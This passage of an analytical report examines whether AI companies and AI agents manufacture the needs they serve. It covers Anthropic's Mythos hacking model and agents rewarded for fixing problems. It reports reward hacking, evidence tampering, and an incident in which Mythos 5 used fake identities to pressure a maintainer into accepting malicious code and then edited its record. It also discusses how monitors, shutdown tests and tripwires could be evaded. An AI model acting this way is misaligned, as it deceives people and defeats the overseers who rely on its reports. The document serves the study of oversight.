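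The two needs also differ in what it would take to remove them. People need telephones to reach each other, however honest the telephone company is, and nobody could remove that need without also taking away the calls. But an employer can correct a biased screener and still have its applications sorted, and applicants would no longer need AI to make up for the bias.

A telephone company could manufacture a need by refusing to connect calls from its rivals' customers, so that people had to buy its service to reach its customers. Hiring software that favoured only text written by its own maker's model would put applicants in the same position. Since several commercial models seem to do about equally well with screeners, applicants can at least choose the cheapest.

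## Claude Mythos and the sale of protection against AI hacking

Anthropic built a model that was unusually good at breaking into software, then offered it to organisations with software to defend. The profit is easier to see here than in the case of biased hiring software, where nobody has shown that an AI company profits from the bias.

### What Anthropic offered, and to whom

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious "zero-day" flaws, meaning flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another had been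 in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

The model could also turn flaws into working attacks, known as exploits. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that this ability worried Anthropic most and was one of its main reasons for restricting access.

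The launch partners of the restricted programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what Anthropic later charged for Fable 5.

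Anthropic widened access to Mythos in stages. By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. It released Mythos 5 that month, but a government order soon took the model offline for nearly three weeks. On 6 October Anthropic opened a larger programme with three levels of access, covering Mythos 5.1 and later models. By November a security team could apply for the level that suited its work, but Anthropic still decided who qualified.

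### The charge and the reply

An article on the Australian site On Line Opinion complained that "they manufacture the danger and the cure" and asked whether Anthropic would act as both poacher and gamekeeper. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, compared the Mythos launch to building a bomb and then telling people, "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* also quotes him conceding that some of the safety concerns were real.

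Altman's joke gets the direction of the money wrong, at least for the first months, because the $100 million in Anthropic's announcement was credit the company was giving away. Free credit is also a good way to win customers. But Altman leads a competitor, and by June OpenAI had its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

In a more careful criticism, published in Persuasion (2026), Julie Guirado of the Center for Humane Technology objects that one company decided alone to build the model, judged it too dangerous to release and chose who would help contain it. She blames incentives more than bad intentions, since every developer can tell itself, "If I don't build it, someone else will."

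Anthropic's reply is close to that sentence. In April, it said that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, so defenders had to start early. In September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that "those models have now arrived", referring to a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, run it privately and alter it.

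The accusation recalls Tilly's racketeer, who threatens to do the damage himself, but Anthropic threatened nobody. The attackers it warned about would mostly be strangers using other companies' models, so the strength of the accusation depends on how much Anthropic's work helped them.

### What was new

Anthropic did not create the flaws. The faulty OpenBSD code dates from about 1999 and has needed fixing ever since. The new danger is that finding and exploiting such flaws has become cheap. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic researcher gave a small version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws. The model combined them into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40.

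If the baseline is a world with no such models, this whole increase in danger counts as manufactured. The need for protection would still be large in that world. In its announcement, Anthropic estimated that cybercrime cost perhaps $500 billion a year before Mythos, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that human researchers were already finding many of the same flaws. This baseline also includes the danger added by the whole AI industry, so attributing all of it to Anthropic assumes that nobody else would have built anything similar.

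The result is very different if the baseline is a Mythos that Anthropic built but never offered to anyone. The partners would have lacked a tool for finding their own flaws, and attackers would have been hindered very little, because Anthropic was not offering it to them anyway. Compared with this baseline, selling access reduced the need for protection, so the manufactured share is negative.

There are two reasons to doubt so favourable a result. Guirado reports that unauthorised users got into Mythos within weeks, and every additional partner is another way in. Fixes can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A programme that leads to thousands of fixes gives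 attackers many such openings, each lasting until people update.

The larger problem is that this baseline takes the building of Mythos for granted, which is what critics object to. Similarly, a mechanic who loosened a hose can't defend himself by saying the driver is better off after he tightened it again.

### How much earlier the danger came

The most informative baseline is a world without Mythos in which Anthropic's rivals continued their work. The research group Epoch AI scores models on an index of cybersecurity ability, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores as of October. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports how often three of these models solved AISI's expert-level tasks.

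| Model | Available in 2026 | Epoch's cyber score | AISI's expert tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 157 | 52.4% |
| Mythos Preview | April, selected organisations only | 165 | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 | 71.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | August, for anyone to download | 160 | – |

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimates from these scores that the best open-weight model matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If Anthropic had been the only company at the frontier, that lag would be a reasonable estimate of how much sooner the ability existed because of Mythos.

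But OpenAI was close behind. On 30 April, 23 days after the Mythos announcement, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. A newer version of Mythos Preview later did better in AISI's tests, completing a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and becoming the first model to complete a second simulation. By 23 June, according to Axios, GPT-5.5-Cyber was outperforming even Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Without Anthropic, some company would therefore have reached this level between three and eleven weeks later.

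Those weeks concern the most advanced models, which their makers can restrict. Attackers gained much more when Z.ai released GLM-5.3 for download in late August. If Z.ai would have built the same model whatever American companies did, Mythos did not bring that date forward. If Z.ai always trails the leader by a fixed time, delaying the leader by three to eleven weeks would have delayed GLM-5.3 by the same amount. Anthropic therefore brought the release of GLM-5.3 forward by between zero and eleven weeks.

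Anthropic may have helped competitors develop similar models. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) quotes a White House memorandum accusing foreign developers of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Mythos itself was hard to distill because so few people had access, but Anthropic's public models were easier to reach. Mythos also gave competitors a model to match. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos, and that another Chinese company, 360, had announced a "Mythos-equivalent" system in June.

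It is better to state Anthropic's contribution in weeks than as a share of the danger, because the share shrinks over time even if the company does nothing. Suppose that without Mythos, attackers would have waited until November for a model like GLM-5.3 instead of getting one at the start of September. By the end of 2026, they would have had it for four months instead of two, so Anthropic would account for half of their time with it. By the end of 2027, they would have had it for 16 months instead of 14, and Anthropic's share would have fallen to an eighth.

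### What the head start was worth

The open-weight lag is also the time defenders have between an ability's first appearance and its release to everyone. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind. CAISI's figure differs from Epoch's partly because Epoch counted back from October, while GLM-5.3 had come out in late August. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

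The best evidence for Anthropic's side of the argument is that Glasswing's first partners had nearly five months with Mythos before GLM-5.3 appeared. If OpenAI had arrived first and put GPT-5.5 straight on sale, as it did in April, attackers and defenders would have got it on the same day. Without Mythos, the danger might have come a few weeks later, but defenders would have lost most of their preparation.

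How much they achieved in that time is less clear. The figure of 10,000 counts flaws that partners found, not flaws they fixed, and finding flaws is now easier than fixing them. The benefit was also uneven. A hospital running Linux gains from a safer kernel once it updates, but one that relies on an obscure booking system gains nothing unless somebody with access to Mythos examined that system too.

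### What outsiders could check

In April, people outside the programme had to take most of this on trust. Anthropic said that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so publishing them would be irresponsible. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it made the company selling the protection almost the only source of evidence about the danger. For many of the flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint of a document. Once it releases the document, others can use the hash to confirm that the text has not changed since April. Until then, nobody can use the hash to tell whether the flaw is serious or even real.

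Still, outsiders could inspect the few flaws that developers had patched, including the one in OpenBSD. AISI had tested the model before the end of April, so Guirado's remark that no independent body had evaluated it can apply only to the time before the launch. Partners could see the results on their own code, although Anthropic had chosen them and was paying for their use of the model. People in the industry told Masnick and Gellis (2026), of the blog Techdirt, that Mythos was good and useful but "not magical".

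Anyone could download GLM-5.3 and test it, which made the danger much easier to check. In Anthropic's own tests on flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. Anthropic benefits from that comparison, because it makes a competitor look reckless and Anthropic's own restrictions look wise. But Irregular, a security research firm, found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks and refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

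The danger was therefore real, but it may have been exaggerated. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and a model that moved freely through them might set off alarms in a real network.

A company that learned all of this would still want to find its security flaws, probably more urgently, but it would not have to buy that search from Anthropic. By the summer it could consider GPT-5.5-Cyber or the security firm Aisle, which claimed to outperform Mythos on several tests. From August it could run GLM-5.3 on its own machines. Reliance on Anthropic did not depend on hiding these alternatives, although hardly any existed for a few weeks in April.

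Anthropic had a list of unpatched flaws that nobody else had. If it had shared the list only with paying customers, the comparison with a protection racket would be a good one. But Anthropic says it reports flaws to whoever maintains the software, and that it did so for the flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux before describing them in public.

### Why the model could hack

Anthropic says that Mythos Preview is good at hacking because it is good at coding and reasoning, and Guirado accepts that nobody intended the ability. The explanation is plausible because a model that can read a program closely enough to repair it can also find where it will break. A general-purpose model from OpenAI showed the same ability three weeks later, which also supports the explanation. That would be a strange coincidence if Anthropic had deliberately added the ability to create demand for protection.

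Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, by contrast, specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai therefore intended the model to have this skill, but it did not necessarily intend to create a need for protection. It says it wants small security teams and open-source developers to have defensive tools. It has also started a programme to audit selected open-source projects, so it too now supplies both the hacking capability and the defence.

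If nobody would pay for AI security work, Anthropic would still train its models to code, because programmers pay for that, and the models would still learn to find flaws. Under the origin test, the need for protection is therefore a by-product of building better coding models.

That conclusion applies to the first Mythos but could change for later ones. Anthropic now runs a security programme with its own tiers and customers. If it gives a future model extra training in writing exploits because those customers pay for it, selling protection will be one reason the danger grows. An investigator would want to know how much of each new model's training is devoted to security tasks, and whether the teams that decide this are also responsible for security revenue.

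Since April, Anthropic has known that a model that is better at coding is likely to be better at hacking, and it has kept releasing better coding models. It can no longer claim to be surprised by the consequences, and it is answerable for them. But knowing about the consequences doesn't make them its reason for releasing the models.

The publicity is a separate matter, because Anthropic chose how to describe its model. A frightening announcement can be accurate and still be good advertising, so Altman could be right to call it "fear-based marketing" even if the danger was real. In Anthropic's favour, keeping the model off general sale presumably cost it some revenue, but only for two months, until it offered everyone Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class.

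### When every company can say the same

The AI industry as a whole created the new danger, because attackers would not have these models if no company had built them. Each company on its own only brought the danger forward by weeks or months. Anthropic can truthfully say that without Mythos it would have come at most eleven weeks later. OpenAI has an even better excuse, since Mythos came before GPT-5.5. Z.ai can say that two American companies already had the ability and that other developers were likely to publish something similar within months.

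This is the same problem as the two hose-loosening garages, but tracing what happened helps less here. An attack carried out with GLM-5.3 can be traced to Z.ai but no further, even if Z.ai was trying to match Mythos and had learned from American models. Tracing therefore clears the leading companies of responsibility, and considering what would change if each company were removed in turn clears nearly all of them.

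The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to divide the responsibility. It adds the companies one at a time and averages how much danger each company adds across every possible order. If there are two companies and either could create the whole danger alone, Anthropic adds all of it when it comes first and none when it comes second, so Anthropic and its rival each get a share of one half. With four such companies, each would get a quarter.

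Under this method, a fifth company would lower everyone else's share to a fifth without making anybody safer, so each company looks better in a more crowded industry. The method also treats all companies alike unless we count how they release their models. A company that vets its users adds less danger than one that publishes weights. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models.

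The excuse is also partly self-fulfilling. Each company builds because it expects the others to, and its progress gives them reason to expect the same. On Line Opinion compares Anthropic's reasoning to the American argument for building the hydrogen bomb, that the Soviet Union would build one anyway. Anthropic correctly predicted that models like Mythos would spread, but this does not prove that it had no part in their spread, because the prediction would also have come true if Mythos had contributed.

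The options for reducing the danger also depend on the baseline. Persuading Anthropic alone to stop would have delayed the danger by at most eleven weeks, and might have taken away defenders' head start. By June, Uren (2026) was arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight progress had overtaken the dispute about restricting one model. A rule binding every developer could achieve more. Guirado proposes independent testing before release and legal liability for foreseeable harm, and Anthropic itself has called for governments to test sufficiently capable models.

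Liability would have to extend beyond the developer whose model an attacker used. If only that developer has to pay, the companies that developed the same capabilities earlier pay nothing for setting the pace of development, and they can go on selling protection against the models that follow.

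## AI agents that could create the problems they solve

Anthropic earns money by selling protection against models like its own, but the model gains nothing from the sale. An AI agent could have its own motive to cause a problem if its training rewarded it for solving that problem.

### A robot that earns a point per mess

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard illustration, a robot that cleans an office. If the robot earns reward for each mess it cleans, it "may intentionally create work" to earn more. If it earns reward for not seeing any messes, it may simply close its eyes.

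In a hypothetical example, staff spill something every ten minutes. The robot takes five minutes to clean up a spill and earns one point each time, so it earns 6 points an hour and stands idle half the time. If it knocks over a cup after each job, it can fill the idle half hour with cleaning and earn 12 points an hour. By the counterfactual test, half of the office's need for cleaning is then manufactured.

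Now suppose that the robot earns nothing for cleaning and loses a point for every minute that a mess is on the floor. It loses 30 points an hour because the staff make six messes, each lasting five minutes. Adding six spills of its own would double the loss, so it no longer has a reason to spill anything.

But something has to measure the mess. If it's the robot's own camera, the robot can cover it and lose no points. If a ceiling camera measures it instead, a robot that covers its own camera and stops work loses 210 points in the first hour, because the first spill stays on the floor for 60 minutes, the second for 50, and so on.

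| What the robot does | Points per hour if it earns 1 per mess cleaned | If it loses 1 per minute of mess its own camera sees | If it loses 1 per minute of mess a ceiling camera sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans up after staff | 6 | −30 | −30 |
| Also makes and cleans its own spills | 12 | −60 | −60 |
| Covers its own camera and stops work | 0 | 0 | −210 |

The robot could still avoid all penalties by covering the ceiling camera, or by locking the staff out of the kitchen so that nobody spills anything. Covering the camera is what Everitt and colleagues call tampering, because it corrupts the information the reward depends on. They distinguish tampering from gaming a badly chosen reward, which is what the spilling robot does. Locking the kitchen does keep the floor clean, but it causes harm that the rule doesn't penalize.

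Combining rewards with penalties is risky because an agent that gets better at repairs can regain a motive to break things, even if the rule stays the same. Suppose the robot earns a point for each mess it cleans and loses a quarter of a point for each minute a mess lies there. If a spill takes five minutes to clean, the robot earns 1 point and loses 1.25, so causing the spill lowers its score. If an upgrade lets it clean the same spill in two minutes, it loses only 0.5 points and comes out ahead by causing the spill.

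Amodei and colleagues also consider capping the reward. A cap of 6 points an hour would stop the spilling on an ordinary day. On a quiet day, when staff made only two messes an hour, the robot could make four more to reach the cap.

The robot doesn't need to plan for this to happen. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, considers the same robot under artificial evolution, which repeatedly copies the best-scoring control programs with small random changes. If two programs clean equally well, the clumsier one will score higher because it makes more mess to clean up, and its descendants will replace the other's.

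### Programs that made their own task easier

The cleaning robot was a thought experiment, but Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built working tests of a related behaviour in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when a learning system changes its own future inputs, as a news recommender does if it makes its audience's clicks easier to predict.

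In the simplest test, a program guesses two random numbers in each round. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each within a single round. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is certain to be zero in the next round.

Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A program that always guesses zero has an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. A program that always guesses just over 0.5 for the second number has an error of about 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 on that number and none on the first. Guessing just over 0.5 increases the error on the second number but makes the next round easier.

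Ordinary training did not produce this trick, because it corrects the program only for its error in the current round, and guessing 0.5 makes that error larger. The behaviour appeared when the researchers added population-based training, without changing what counted as a good score. This method trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Copies that happened to guess high had easier rounds afterwards, so they scored better and were copied more often.

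A second test let an agent give up half a point now to gain a whole point in the next round. The researchers trained it to maximise only its current reward, so it should have refused. Agents under ordinary training did refuse, but large populations often learned to accept. Agents trained by Q-learning, a common method that involves no population, also learned to accept in three runs out of five. Training an agent to be short-sighted therefore does not reliably stop it from giving up reward now to get more later.

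The researchers then simulated a news site. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked the articles came back more often. The audience therefore drifted under any training method, but with population-based training, users' interests changed faster and further as the predictions improved. This extra drift appeared only in recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, apparently because weaker ones could not exploit changes in the audience.

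Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this by rotating the programs among copies of the environment, so that when one program made the next round easier, a different program benefited. This nearly eliminated the behaviour in the two simple tests but did not work on the simulated news site.

These were tiny programs in worlds designed to include the incentive, and making people predictable is different from giving them a problem. But the results show that a new training method can lead a system to act on an incentive that was already there. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) followed this up by arguing that recommenders trained for long-term results have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences, and that designers should estimate the shifts before releasing a system. By 2024, research on chatbots trained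 on user feedback had shown that a language model could learn to mislead the particular users who would reward it for doing so.

### What more recent systems have done

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built or studied them. Many describe a system earning its reward in a way nobody had intended, but none describes a system creating a problem in order to solve it.

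The nearest case involves agents that played the combat game StarCraft II and earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some enemies have shields that grow back. The agents repeatedly let these shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the enemies. They kept a problem going because doing so earned reward, but the regrowth was built into the game.

Other systems registered a success without solving the problem. One agent, whose training used a language model's judgements of progress, had to find a character called the Oracle deep in a dungeon. It stayed on the first level and ate a hallucinogenic mould, which made the appearance of monsters change at random. When a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle, the game recorded a success. The agent was credited with success in 40% of its attempts.

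Faking a solution is usually less work than causing a problem and then solving it. Most training tasks also start with the problem already set, so the system has no opportunity to create another. An agent has that opportunity when it looks after something for a long time and can also break it, as the cleaning robot can. The collection is therefore weak evidence about such agents, especially since Dharna and colleagues chose cases that surprised researchers and mostly left out staged tests of manipulation.

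A current model has, however, put covert pressure on a real person. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

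In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

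The agent did all this to complete the challenge. It was not offering to fix anything, and a successful attack would have given the maintainer no new reason to use Mythos 5. The incident therefore manufactured no need, but it does show that a model can deceive people and cover its tracks without being told to. An agent would have to do both to hide its part in a crisis.

The conditions were also unusual. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although it also broke them in runs with the right instructions. When AISI published its report in August, it could not say when the agent understood that its targets were real. Anthropic replied that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about evaluating such agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during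 testing* (2026). As it recounts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had already disclosed three incidents of its own, in which Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and got into real computer systems.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested a more relevant behaviour in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed cases. In some scenarios the model faced replacement, which would give an agent that wanted to seem indispensable the most reason to cause trouble. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and the researchers did not look for damage that a model could later take credit for repairing.

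Neither AISI's incident report nor *AI Finds A Way* describes an AI system that created a problem to make people rely on it, and this behavior remains a prediction for now.

### An engineered crisis

In the most alarming version of the prediction, an AI system causes a crisis, or convinces people that one is coming, and then offers what looks like the only solution. People in an emergency may give it access and authority they would otherwise refuse.

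*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that evidence for one step on a path to catastrophe is not evidence for the whole path. If a model lies to a maintainer, that does not show that it could cause a crisis, conceal its role, end the crisis and keep the powers it gained. The paper also argues that such behaviour would not require malice, because extra resources or freedom of action can help with many tasks.

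Suppose an AI system runs a region's electricity grid, and last year it reported 12 near-blackouts and prevented a blackout each time. Before it took over, the operators recorded about five near-blackouts a year. The region has since added solar farms and data centres, which might explain the increase.

If all 12 near-blackouts would have happened anyway, none of the need for rescue is manufactured. If the system caused nine of them by running power lines too close to their limits, the manufactured share is 75%. If it made up all 12, the share is 100%. The operators must know what the grid would have done without the system to tell which figure is right. But the system supplied the readings, the forecasts and the record of its own actions, so the operators can't distinguish a blackout it averted from one that was never coming.

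The disclosure test fails for the same reason. An investigator can't tell the operators what caused the near-blackouts if the only evidence comes from the system under suspicion. The analysts who examined the Polish trains could compare trains that ran with trains that didn't, but the region has only one grid. Both tests also become harder to run as operators come to need the system more, because they can't risk switching it off to see what happens.

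The origin test is more robust because the developer holds some of the evidence it needs. Training records may show whether the system earned reward for averting emergencies or lost reward whenever one arose. The same difference separates rewarding the robot for each mess it cleans up from penalising it for mess on the floor. A reward for averting emergencies would establish that the system had a motive to cause them, but not that it acted on that motive.

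### Records the system cannot alter

The operators can collect evidence that doesn't pass through the system. The frequency of the current is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so a cheap recorder plugged into a wall socket can log it. If the system reports a sudden drop in frequency that none of the recorders show, it has probably invented the problem. The operators can also keep a log of the system's commands that the system can add to but not change. They might then discover that it had shut down the same line ten minutes before each emergency.

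AI systems have interfered with evidence they could reach. The Mythos 5 agent edited the record of its own actions. Dharna and colleagues describe another case involving FunSearch, a Google DeepMind program that writes code to solve mathematical problems. It found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. AISI, by contrast, discovered its July incident through a separate source of evidence, its security monitoring, which detected unusual traffic leaving a test machine.

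Good records can show what happened but not what would have happened otherwise. Engineers might agree that the system shut down a line and still disagree about whether that was sabotage, a mistake or a sensible precaution. Storing records securely also can't correct a false reading from a sensor the system controls.

Somebody also has to examine the records. After the July incident, AISI searched about 40,000 old test transcripts containing nearly four million messages for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A grid operator would need software to do most of a search that size, and would then have to trust it.

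### Diagnosis by unrelated systems or people

A second AI system could judge whether each emergency was real, but it should see the raw readings and not the first system's explanation of them. In a study by Dharna and colleagues, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another sorted them by the skills they required. The first model began adding comments that described simple code as a test of advanced skills, and the second sorted the puzzles according to those comments. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code, without the comments.

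Suppose the second system examines the raw readings and confirms eight of the 12 near-blackouts. The first system may have invented the other four, or the second may have missed them. Even for the eight it confirms, the second system may be able to show that a line was overloaded but not whether a different decision an hour earlier would have prevented the overload.

The two systems also need to be unrelated, because systems built on the same model may make the same mistakes or even cooperate. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. A system from a rival supplier is less likely to share these flaws, but the rival would profit if its competitor were found at fault.

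Human engineers are less likely to share an AI system's blind spots, and a human reviewer stopped the malicious code in July. But they are slower and more expensive, and they lose their skill if the system does all the work. In an emergency they may have to follow the system's advice and investigate afterwards. That is less dangerous if any extra authority they give the system expires after a few days, so that renewing it requires a decision made in calmer conditions.

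### Planned periods without the system

The most direct way to restore the counterfactual test is to run the grid without the system. Suppose the operators switch it off for ten weeks, chosen at random. If all 12 of last year's near-blackouts were genuine, they should expect about 2.3 during those weeks, with a 10% chance of seeing none. If the system caused nine of the 12, they should expect about 0.6, with a 56% chance of seeing none. Seeing none would therefore favour the second explanation by between five and six to one.

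That is useful evidence but far from proof, and gathering it could be dangerous. If the system isn't causing the emergencies, the operators will probably face two or three real ones without its help. They could limit the danger by choosing weeks when demand is low, but emergencies are rarer then, so they would learn less.

The result can also mislead. Investigators should count how many emergencies begin during the break, because how well people cope would show only how dependent they are, as with the factory that dismissed its mechanics. A system could also leave the grid fragile just before a planned break in its use, and the trouble that followed would make it look indispensable. Unannounced breaks, with an inspection of the grid at each handover, would make this harder.

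The system may also behave well only while someone is testing it. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment on computer programs that copied themselves and evolved. The experimenters tested each mutant separately and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to stop copying when they encountered the test's inputs, while their copying rate outside the test kept rising.

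A safer experiment is to replace the system instead of removing it, for example by having two suppliers exchange regions every few months. If the near-blackouts followed one system from region to region, that system would be the likely cause, but if they stayed in one region, the likely cause would be that region's power lines or weather. Exchanging regions also weakens the incentive to cause trouble, because if a system left a grid fragile, its rival would get the credit for the rescues. However, Krueger and colleagues tried essentially the same rotation, and it failed in the more realistic of their experiments. It also requires paying for two systems, and if both suppliers reward rescues, both systems may cause emergencies.

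Operators can take larger risks in a simulation. Amodei and colleagues suggest "trip wires", which are opportunities to cheat that designers plant and monitor. A simulated grid could include a fault that the system can trigger, apparently unnoticed, and then take credit for repairing. A system that triggers the fault has clearly failed the test, but one that doesn't may either be safe or have recognised the trap.

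### The same result without a scheming system

An engineered crisis doesn't require a system that schemes. Suppose the grid company tries two versions of its software for a year. The cautious version keeps spare power stations ready, so only three emergencies arise, and it averts a blackout each time. The other keeps little in reserve, so 12 emergencies arise, and it averts a blackout in each of those too. If the company ranks versions by emergencies averted, it will keep the second. If it develops the next version from that one and ranks the results the same way, the reserve may shrink further.

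The company has unintentionally selected for trouble, much as evolution would select for clumsy cleaning robots. Its engineers may make the same mistake even without a formal ranking, because they remember the 12 rescues but never saw the emergencies that the cautious version prevented.

Such a pattern should be easier to detect than a deliberate one, since software that isn't hiding anything has no reason to edit records or behave differently during a test. But the advantage may not last. If the company discards every version it catches causing emergencies and keeps rewarding rescues, the remaining versions will tend to be those that cause emergencies in ways the records don't show.

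The company can remove the pressure if it ranks versions by how few emergencies arise. It should count those emergencies with meters that the software doesn't control. Otherwise, a version that failed to report some of its near-blackouts, like the robot that covers its camera, would rank higher.
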